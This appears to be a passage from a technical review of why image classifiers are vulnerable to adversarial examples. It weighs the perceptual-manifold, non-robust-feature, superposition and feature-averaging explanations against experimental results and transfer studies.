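$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the input dimension $D$ is 3,072. A network's perceptual manifold for "cat" includes any pattern of pixels that it confidently labels a cat, even if a person would not see one. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this set spreads through so much of the input space that every image of a dog or a truck lies close to it. The size of this set, unlike the number of pixels, depends on training, so a developer could in principle reduce it.

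Nobody can list all the images in the set, so they drew samples from it by gradient ascent:

1. They started from an image of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. They computed the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen class and moved the image a small step along it.
3. They clipped any value below 0 or above 1.
4. They repeated the last two steps until the network's confidence exceeded 90%.

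They then summarised about a million such samples with the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the samples vary in. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a participation ratio of 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance.

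For a standard network on CIFAR-10, with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images in each class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and the most robust networks averaged about 250. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment", because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

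Samples from the standard network looked like noise. The network of Peng and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, produced a few samples that a person could recognise as a deer, a dog or a horse. These came from the classes with its lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural images barely better than chance.

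The pattern was similar for larger images. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, had a ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. These estimates are less reliable because they were still rising at a million samples and the reported values conflict. The text gives about 150 for the most robust networks, while a figure caption gives 2,138 for one class of a highly robust network.

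### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the manifold with a simple shape, a flat ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ dimensions and has no thickness in the others. They calculated the average squared distance from a random point in the cube to an ellipsoid with a random centre:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

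where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/6. In each of the $d$ directions in which the ellipsoid extends, it may reach as far as the point. In each of the other $D - d$ directions it cannot, so each adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average.

| Dimension $d$ | First term | Corresponding distance |
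|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 1.4 |

The argument depends on the drop in squared distance from 509 to 2. A squared distance of 2 is a distance of 1.4, which is within the L2 norm of 1.74 that an attacker can reach at 8/255. But the second term adds to the distance when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance at full dimension was about 50, so the distance was about 7, four times what the attacker can cover.

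The formula also fits robust networks badly. Even the best of them loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. But with 250 dimensions, the first term gives a distance of 21.7, only 4% less than with 20. If dimension determined vulnerability in this way, the most robust networks would be almost as hard to fool as a classifier whose manifolds had as few dimensions as the sets of natural images.

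Salvatore and colleagues measured the distance on real networks too, by recording how far gradient ascent moved each noise image. The average squared distance was close to zero for networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Distances were slightly shorter for photographs but followed the same pattern.

A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, while attacks on the same kind of network succeed with changes of at most 1.74. These figures are compatible because an adversarial example doesn't have to lie on a perceptual manifold. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label at any confidence, but a point on the manifold must be assigned to one chosen class with 90% confidence. For robust networks, the distance to the manifold is therefore a poor guide to the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

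### What the participation ratio measures

The sampling method has a large effect on the result. Pure noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, or about 3,063 when estimated from a million samples. The standard network's figure of 3,060 is almost the same. For a million noise images of ImageNet size, the estimate would be about 130,800, also close to the value reported for ResNet-50. Gradient ascent had evidently reached 90% confidence before it changed the noise much.

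This confirms that a standard network will confidently label almost any noise image a cat after a small change. But the samples come from the parts of the manifold nearest to the noise, and they may not represent the rest. The participation ratio and the measured distance are also not independent, because an image that moves only a short way keeps the statistics of noise and so almost necessarily has a high ratio.

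A set can have a low participation ratio without being thin, although the ellipsoid formula assumes otherwise. Suppose we take noise images and brighten or darken each whole image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.074. Ignoring clipping, one direction now has a variance of 17 and the other 3,071 keep a variance of 1/12. The participation ratio drops to 240, about the level of the most robust networks, although the images still vary in every direction. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because if a network is more than 90% confident about an image, a small enough change in any direction will leave its confidence above 90%.

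The comparison with people has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues use the dataset's photographs to represent human perception, but a person would also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with some noise added. The set of all images that people confidently call cats is therefore larger than the set of cat photographs, and nobody has sampled it the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks.

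The 90% confidence threshold also affects standard and robust networks differently. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test images, while robust networks are typically 60–70% confident about those they classify correctly. The manifold of a standard network therefore includes most photographs of the class, while that of a robust network excludes a typical photograph. This difference could explain part of the downward trend. For two of the robust networks, including that of Bartoldson and colleagues, gradient ascent failed to produce samples for one class.

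*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same researchers, reports the opposite trend, with more accurate and more robust networks having higher-dimensional high-confidence regions. The study estimated the dimension of these regions by checking whether random flat slices through the input space intersect them. It tested robustness to corrupted images rather than to attacks, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the answer may depend on how researchers define and measure dimension.

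The evidence that dimension causes vulnerability is also only correlational. Adversarial training could lower the participation ratio as a side effect. It makes the network's slope gentler, so gradient ascent has to change a noise image much more before the network classifies it with high confidence. If the changes to different images are similar, the samples will vary mainly in a few directions, and the ratio will fall even if dimension has no effect on robustness.

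A network can be more robust than a standard one and still have a high participation ratio for some classes. Of the 18 networks, the one that Wong and colleagues trained with single-step attacks has 43.2% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard network, but its participation ratio is 1,397 for dogs and still 3,016 for frogs. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower this ratio, so the comparison can't show whether lowering it would make a network more robust.

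## The explanation from learned features

Two further explanations of adversarial examples start from features, the patterns in an image that a network relies on. Distances in input space do not identify these patterns. According to the first explanation, attacks reverse faint features that actually predict the correct label. According to the second, a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so changing some of them disturbs the others.

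### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary training makes a network use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ears and a tail are evidence for "cat", but a faint texture might be too, and the training loss doesn't favour the ears. If an attacker can reverse the texture with a tiny change, the network will mislabel the picture even though it has learned something true about pictures of cats.

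They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if this still holds when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

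A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task contains a feature of each kind. If the strong feature equals the label 90% of the time, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.74. The sum of the 10,000 weak features, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which the same attack lowers to −0.95.

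Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours the sum. Adversarial training favours the strong feature, just as it removes faint cues from a linear classifier.

### Removing non-robust features from the data

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. Its second-to-last layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, from which the last layer computes the class scores. They rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image in three steps:

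1. They picked another training image at random, whatever its label.
2. They changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to $g(x)$.
3. They gave the result the label of $x$.

The rebuilt image roughly matches $x$ on the features that the robust network uses. The rest of the image comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. An L2 budget of 0.5, the larger of the two in the table, can change every pixel value by about 2.3/255.

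| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | L2 attack at 0.25 | L2 attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network, starting from noise | Ordinary | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

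Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave substantial robustness, although the new network was never trained on adversarial examples. The control in the last row used images rebuilt with an ordinary network instead of a robust one. Training on these images gave good clean accuracy but no robustness, so rebuilding alone does not explain the protection. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used for rebuilding.

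Ilyas and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and by trying a loss function from Carlini and Wagner. Neither test lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points.

The protection is much weaker than adversarial training provides, partly because the rebuilt images differ from real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network trained on images rebuilt from noise had 62.5% accuracy on rebuilt test images and 48.3% on real ones.

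### Training on images that look mislabelled

Even if removing non-robust features helps, they might be accidents of a particular training set that predict nothing on new images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. They took each training image, chose a wrong label $t$, and used 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary network to perturb the image until the network classified it as $t$. They then relabelled the image as $t$ and trained a new network on the perturbed images with their new labels.

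To a person, nearly every image in this training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation towards "dog" is labelled "dog". If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network could not learn from them what real dogs look like. Ilyas and colleagues tested the network on unaltered images with their correct labels, from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories such as dog, bird and insect.

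| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The network also reached 55% with random targets and 44% with next-class targets on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

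The next-class version is the harder test. "Deer" comes after "cat" in the list of CIFAR-10 classes, so every cat in the training set is labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would classify real cats as deer and score close to zero. Instead, the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next-class label only 16.2% of the time. It had learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the visible content, although both predicted the training labels.

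The outcome reversed when an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations. A small change to an image barely affects that network's features, so the perturbations carried little information about $t$. The new network chose the next-class label for 65.5% of test images and the correct label for 5.8%.

These results count against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that the strongest adversarial examples come from overfitting. A pattern that exists only because a network overfitted its training images should not help another network classify new ones.

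### Objections and answers

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected comments from other researchers. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations might also change robust features slightly, so a network trained with random targets could learn something from those features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh could obtain only a small amount of test accuracy this way. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the next-class version, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer.

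Another comment suggested that the second experiment was a case of distillation, in which one network learns by copying another's outputs. Every label in the experiment is the first network's answer for the perturbed image, so the new network may simply have been copying it. The reply in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* is that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but only if the perturbations contained useful ones, which is the hypothesis under test.

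The strongest challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructed adversarial examples that exploit errors in one particular classifier rather than properties of the data. Nakkiran chose perturbations that fool the network under attack but do not transfer to others. A new network trained on these examples did not learn to classify real images. This result also weakens the distillation objection, because the labels on his examples matched the first network's answers, and that match alone did not teach the new network to classify real images.

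Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, and that networks will stay vulnerable as long as training does not discourage them from using these features. If both kinds of adversarial example exist, a network that stopped using non-robust features could still have examples of Nakkiran's kind. Neither experiment measures what share of successful attacks exploits features that predict the label.

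Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, helped to identify a related gap in the definition. For example, the strong feature above, with a usefulness of 0.8, can be added to an unrelated pattern that predicts nothing but that an attacker can shift by 2. Scaled to variance 1, the combination has a usefulness of 0.57, which falls to −0.89 under attack. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though the part that the attacker manipulates is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but reply that a network trained on such manipulations would not have generalised to real images, whereas theirs did.

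In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help methods that learn from images without labels. They tried contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two versions of the same image; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use to any of these methods, whereas robust features and ordinary images worked well across them. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels.

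This narrows the original claim without refuting it, because Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness by agreement with the label, and a pattern can agree with the label without helping a network to fill in a missing patch. Their claim is harder to reconcile with a second finding by Li, Wang and colleagues, that networks trained on robust features without labels or attacks were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Filtering the data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust, at least with these methods.

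### How adversarial training reweights features

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. Two classes follow normal distributions with averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma_i^2$ in each direction $i$. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the first direction has $\mu_1 = 1$ and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has $\mu_2 = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two directions are equally informative, because in each the class average lies one standard deviation from zero. But to move an image from one class average to the other, an attacker has to change it by 2 in the first direction and by only 0.2 in the second. The classifier's weights are 1 and 10, so it is more sensitive to the second direction, where the attacker needs the smaller change.

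Adversarial training against a small L2 attack finds the same averages but acts as if the variances were larger. For a slightly relaxed version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that each variance $\sigma^2$ becomes

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ shrinks to zero along with the attack budget. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the two variances go from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 0.73, so the second direction no longer dominates. The classifier gives up some accuracy in return.

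The weights of a linear classifier are also its gradient, and adversarial training turns this gradient towards the line between the class averages. In this example, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.20 to 0.82. Tanay and Griffin measured vulnerability by the same angle, but they attributed the classifier's tilt away from that line to overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain the tilt here, because the tilted classifier is the most accurate one possible even with unlimited data.

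### Gradients and representations people can recognise

Something similar happens in deep networks. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues displayed input gradients as pictures. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges and shapes of the object for adversarially trained ones. Unlike attacks on ordinary networks, large-budget attacks on adversarially trained networks tended to produce pictures that a person would see as belonging to the new class.

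In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Logan Engstrom and colleagues examined the list of numbers that a network computes just before its class scores. They adjusted an image until its list matched that of a target image. With a robust network, the result looked like the target, whereas an ordinary network could compute almost identical lists for two images that looked nothing alike. Adjusting an image to activate a single neuron of a robust network also produced recognisable patterns.

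The training images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt from noise show the same contrast. Those rebuilt with a robust network resemble the originals, while those rebuilt with an ordinary network do not. But in a later experiment by Salvatore and colleagues, only a few of the images that a highly robust network confidently assigned to a class were recognisable to a person.

The non-robust features view predicts these results, because a network that ignores patterns too faint for people to notice has to rely more on visible ones. The view also raises a problem for methods that explain ordinary networks by smoothing or simplifying their gradients until they look sensible. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this hides features the network uses, so researchers who want both faithful and readable explanations have to change how they train the network.

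### More features than dimensions

The experiments with mislabelled images show that perturbations can contain useful patterns, but not how a network represents those patterns internally. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, with length 1, and is active with strength $a_i$, the layer's output is approximately

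$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, and researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. The result depended on sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero. When features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

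The price is interference. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

In the pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. A ReLU unit removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can suppress the small positive ones. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

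An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.2. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but activating all 50 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.5. This sum has the same form as the worst-case shift of a linear score, with the overlaps in place of the weights. A bias of −0.3 would cancel the effect of any one of these features even at full strength, but it would reduce the combined effect only from 0.5 to 0.2. The network would then behave as if the target feature were present, although nothing in the image resembles it, and the attacker can do the same in the next layer.

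Non-robust features are patterns in the data, whereas interference depends on how a network arranges what it has learned. The target in this example could be a sensible feature, such as the presence of fur, that would be hard to fake if it had its own dimension.

### Testing the link in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the earlier experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained each network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct all 100. They measured superposition by adding up the squared lengths of the stored directions and dividing by the number of dimensions. A network that stores 60 features at full length in 20 dimensions scores 3, and any score above 1 means that features overlap.

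They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, then attacked each with an L2 perturbation of 10% of the average input's length. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. When they reproduced the attack designed by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was 0.99. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs.

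Adversarial training also lowered superposition at a given level of sparsity, and it roughly halved the average interference between features in the networks compared. In an ordinary network, clean inputs activated few features that interfered with each other, while adversarial inputs activated many. In an adversarially trained network, both activated few.

Sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so the first result doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, because sparser inputs give an attacker fewer active units to use. Their main attack takes a single gradient step, and such attacks have often made networks look more robust than they are. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than ordinary ones with the same amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

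### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can measure every overlap. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured overlap indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This small network approximates a layer's output by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a layer holds more overlapping features, a dictionary of fixed size should reproduce its output less accurately.

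Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one trained ordinarily and the others adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the more robust networks have less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation.

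Adversarial training may simplify a layer's outputs so that they vary in fewer directions. An autoencoder would then reconstruct them better even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis's description of the networks also does not match a standard ResNet-18, whose last layers have 512 channels. They report layers with up to 2,048.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active for clean and attacked images. In the last of the network's four stages, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, which is expected if attacks exploit interference. Under FGSM it was only 128. They attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack, but FGSM also often fools ordinary networks, so an attack may not need to activate many extra features. They corrected the chart of these results in September 2025, after finding an error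 that had exaggerated the effect.

The larger gap is that they changed robustness in ResNet-18 and looked for a change in superposition. Nobody had a way to change superposition directly in such a network, so they could not test whether lowering it makes a real network robust.

### Interference between classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) avoids part of the measurement problem by studying only the last layer. There each class has a known direction $w_c$, and its score is $w_c \cdot h$. If there are more classes than dimensions, these directions have to overlap, as in a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

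They began with an artificial task, which in its simplest form is to say which of several input numbers is the largest. A linear network compresses the numbers into fewer dimensions through a matrix $W_e$ and computes a score for each. The perturbation $\delta$ shifts the compressed representation by $W_e\delta$. For a fixed L2 length, it therefore raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ the most if

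$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The attacker changes each input according to how its direction aligns with the difference between the two classes, even if the input belongs to neither class.

In the pentagon example, suppose that the inputs are 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and that their directions are the corners of the pentagon in order. The network scores the first class at 0.75 and the second at 0.69, so it answers correctly. Raising the third input from 0 to 0.07 lowers the first score to 0.698 and raises the second to 0.707. The network now chooses the second class, although the first input is still the largest and the attacker has changed neither of the first two. Changing the third input shifts the gap between the two scores more than an equal change to either of the first two inputs would.

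PGD attacks on these networks closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD is designed to follow that gradient. In a more informative test, the network had as many dimensions as classes, so it stored every class at right angles to the others. None of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing which class was correct.

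Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. They computed how strongly an attack pushed the image towards each class other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. Some correlation is unavoidable because all ten scores depend on only two numbers.

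With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 under light weight decay. Strong weight decay reduced the number of directions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

So overlap between classes shapes attacks when a network has too few dimensions to keep the classes separate, but it explains little about an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has more than enough dimensions for ten classes and is still easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may interfere with each other, but measuring them takes sparse autoencoders or similar tools. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

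### Which features adversarial training removes

Adversarial training may reduce superposition by making the network discard non-robust features, which would connect the two explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this with the same kind of toy network. A feature was counted as discarded if the length of its direction fell below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks discarded more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels reported.

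Elimadi then labelled 30 features as robust and 70 as non-robust in advance, multiplying the values of the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The design almost guarantees this outcome. Non-robust features have 1/30 of the amplitude of robust ones, so a mistake in reconstructing one adds about 1/900 as much to the squared error. The attack budget is 10% of the average input's length, which is about 0.9 at 90% sparsity. Non-robust features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake any one of them with a fraction of the budget. The network therefore gains almost nothing by storing them.

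Elimadi also chose the four levels of sparsity because the adversarially trained network consistently drops more features at those levels. Outside this range, both kinds of network dropped most features or kept nearly all of them. His finding that dropped features interfere more than retained ones is hard to interpret because he scaled all directions to the same length before comparing them. The direction of a feature that the network has almost stopped storing may be little more than a leftover from training.

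"Non-robust" also means something different here. The toy network reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict, so a feature cannot be useful in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation. The experiment shows that discarding weak features can reduce superposition, but no one has tested whether real networks do this under adversarial training.

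### Feature averaging

A network can also be fragile when it has enough room for every feature and every feature is robust. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies data in $k$ clusters. Some clusters belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

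A network would be robust if each hidden neuron detected one cluster. Gradient descent instead finds a solution in which every neuron for the positive class has nearly the same weights, proportional to the average of all the positive centres, and the negative neurons do the same with the negative centres. This network classifies almost all new points correctly, but an attacker can shift every cluster's contribution at once by moving the input away from one average and towards the other. The distance needed is about $\sqrt{d/k}$, whereas the robust solution withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

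With 3,072 input values and ten clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 17.5. The midpoint between two centres is 39 from each, so a classifier with one detector per cluster could have its boundary more than twice as far away. With 100 clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ drops to 5.5, while the distance to the midpoint remains 39.

Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the developer trains the network to predict the cluster instead of only the class, gradient descent learns one detector per cluster, and adding up the cluster probabilities for each class gives a classifier with nearly the best possible robustness. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because a network that gradient descent does not learn could predict every cluster correctly and still be fragile.

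The researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels resisted PGD better on the two-group task than one trained on the two group labels. Training on all ten labels also gave better resistance on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones.

The theorem requires the number of input values to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is around ten billion. The theorem also assumes clusters at right angles, which real images do not form, and the proof covers only a small network that starts from very small random weights. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten labels, yet it produces networks with almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets, so averaging across the labelled classes cannot be the main cause of their vulnerability. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture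 that networks also merge finer features within a class, such as the parts of an object. They cite other researchers' experiments in which labelling those parts made object recognition considerably more robust.

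## Tests that separate the explanations

Experiments support every explanation so far, but many of the results fit a rival explanation equally well. For example, adversarial training makes a network's gradients look more like real objects, which may be because it removes non-robust features or because it straightens a tilted boundary. The explanations differ more clearly on whether the weakness lies in the data, the input space or the network, whether adversarial examples lie inside or outside the set of natural images, and whether the same ones fool independently trained networks.

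| Account | Where the weakness lies | On or off the set of natural images | Shared by independent networks | Same predictions as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pockets | Network | Off | No | None |
| Too much linearity | Network | No prediction | Yes | Non-robust features, except on where the weakness lies |
| Boundary tilting | Network | Off | If the networks are alike | Superposition |
| Concentration of measure | Input space | On | Yes | None |
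| High-dimensional perceptual manifolds | Network | Off | No prediction | None |
| Non-robust features | Data | No prediction | Yes | Too much linearity, except on where the weakness lies |
| Superposition | Network | Off | If the networks are alike | Boundary tilting |

The concentration of measure explanation concerns errors on inputs that the data could contain, such as points on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres. The superposition explanation predicts errors on inputs that the data would not contain because, as Stevinson and colleagues argue, natural images do not activate features in the combinations that an attack exploits.

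### Transfer between independently trained networks

Most early evidence of transfer came from MNIST. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured it on ImageNet with three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, built untargeted adversarial examples on one network at a time, and tested them on the other four, whose accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%.

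These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of 8 to any value. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 still fooled the network under attack but transferred poorly to other networks.

Targeted attacks gave a different result. The attacked network always chose the target label, but the other networks chose it for only 0–4% of the images. Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and tested the fifth, which chose the target label for 11–46% of the images. A pattern that really indicates the target class should push any accurate network towards that class. These results therefore suggest that much of a targeted perturbation made using one network exploits peculiarities of that network, and that attacking several together helps to find patterns they share.

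They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that attacks transfer because the networks all resemble the same linear classifier. But two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance.

For one photograph of an anemone fish, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels each network assigned across a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The five networks' decision boundaries nearly coincided, and all were closer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction. Only VGG-16 had a small pocket of wrong labels inside its correct region. This is the kind of pocket Szegedy and colleagues proposed, and adversarial examples inside it would not transfer to the other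 networks.

### What transfer depends on

According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial examples that transfer can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and dataset. Recent studies have looked for the reasons.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" specific to one network. It does this with four copies of the attacked network, each trained from a different random starting point. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, bugs often required smaller perturbations, but above a certain perturbation size, most adversarial examples used non-robust features. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that small perturbations transfer poorly. Both kinds of attack required larger perturbations on adversarially trained networks.

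The copies had the same architecture, training procedure and data, so a weakness they share need not come from the data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors depended more on a shared underlying architecture under one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data under another.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD examples transfer weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports the strongest transfer between adversarially trained networks, with accuracy falling to about 12% in one test with vision transformers. If non-robust features caused most transfer, networks trained to ignore them should share fewer adversarial examples. Perhaps adversarial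 training removes more of each network's peculiarities than of the weaknesses that networks share.

Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition can produce transfer too. They trained toy networks that squeezed seven classes into two dimensions, and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data:

- When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the inputs for pairs of classes were active together, 33% transferred.
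- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, 98% transferred.

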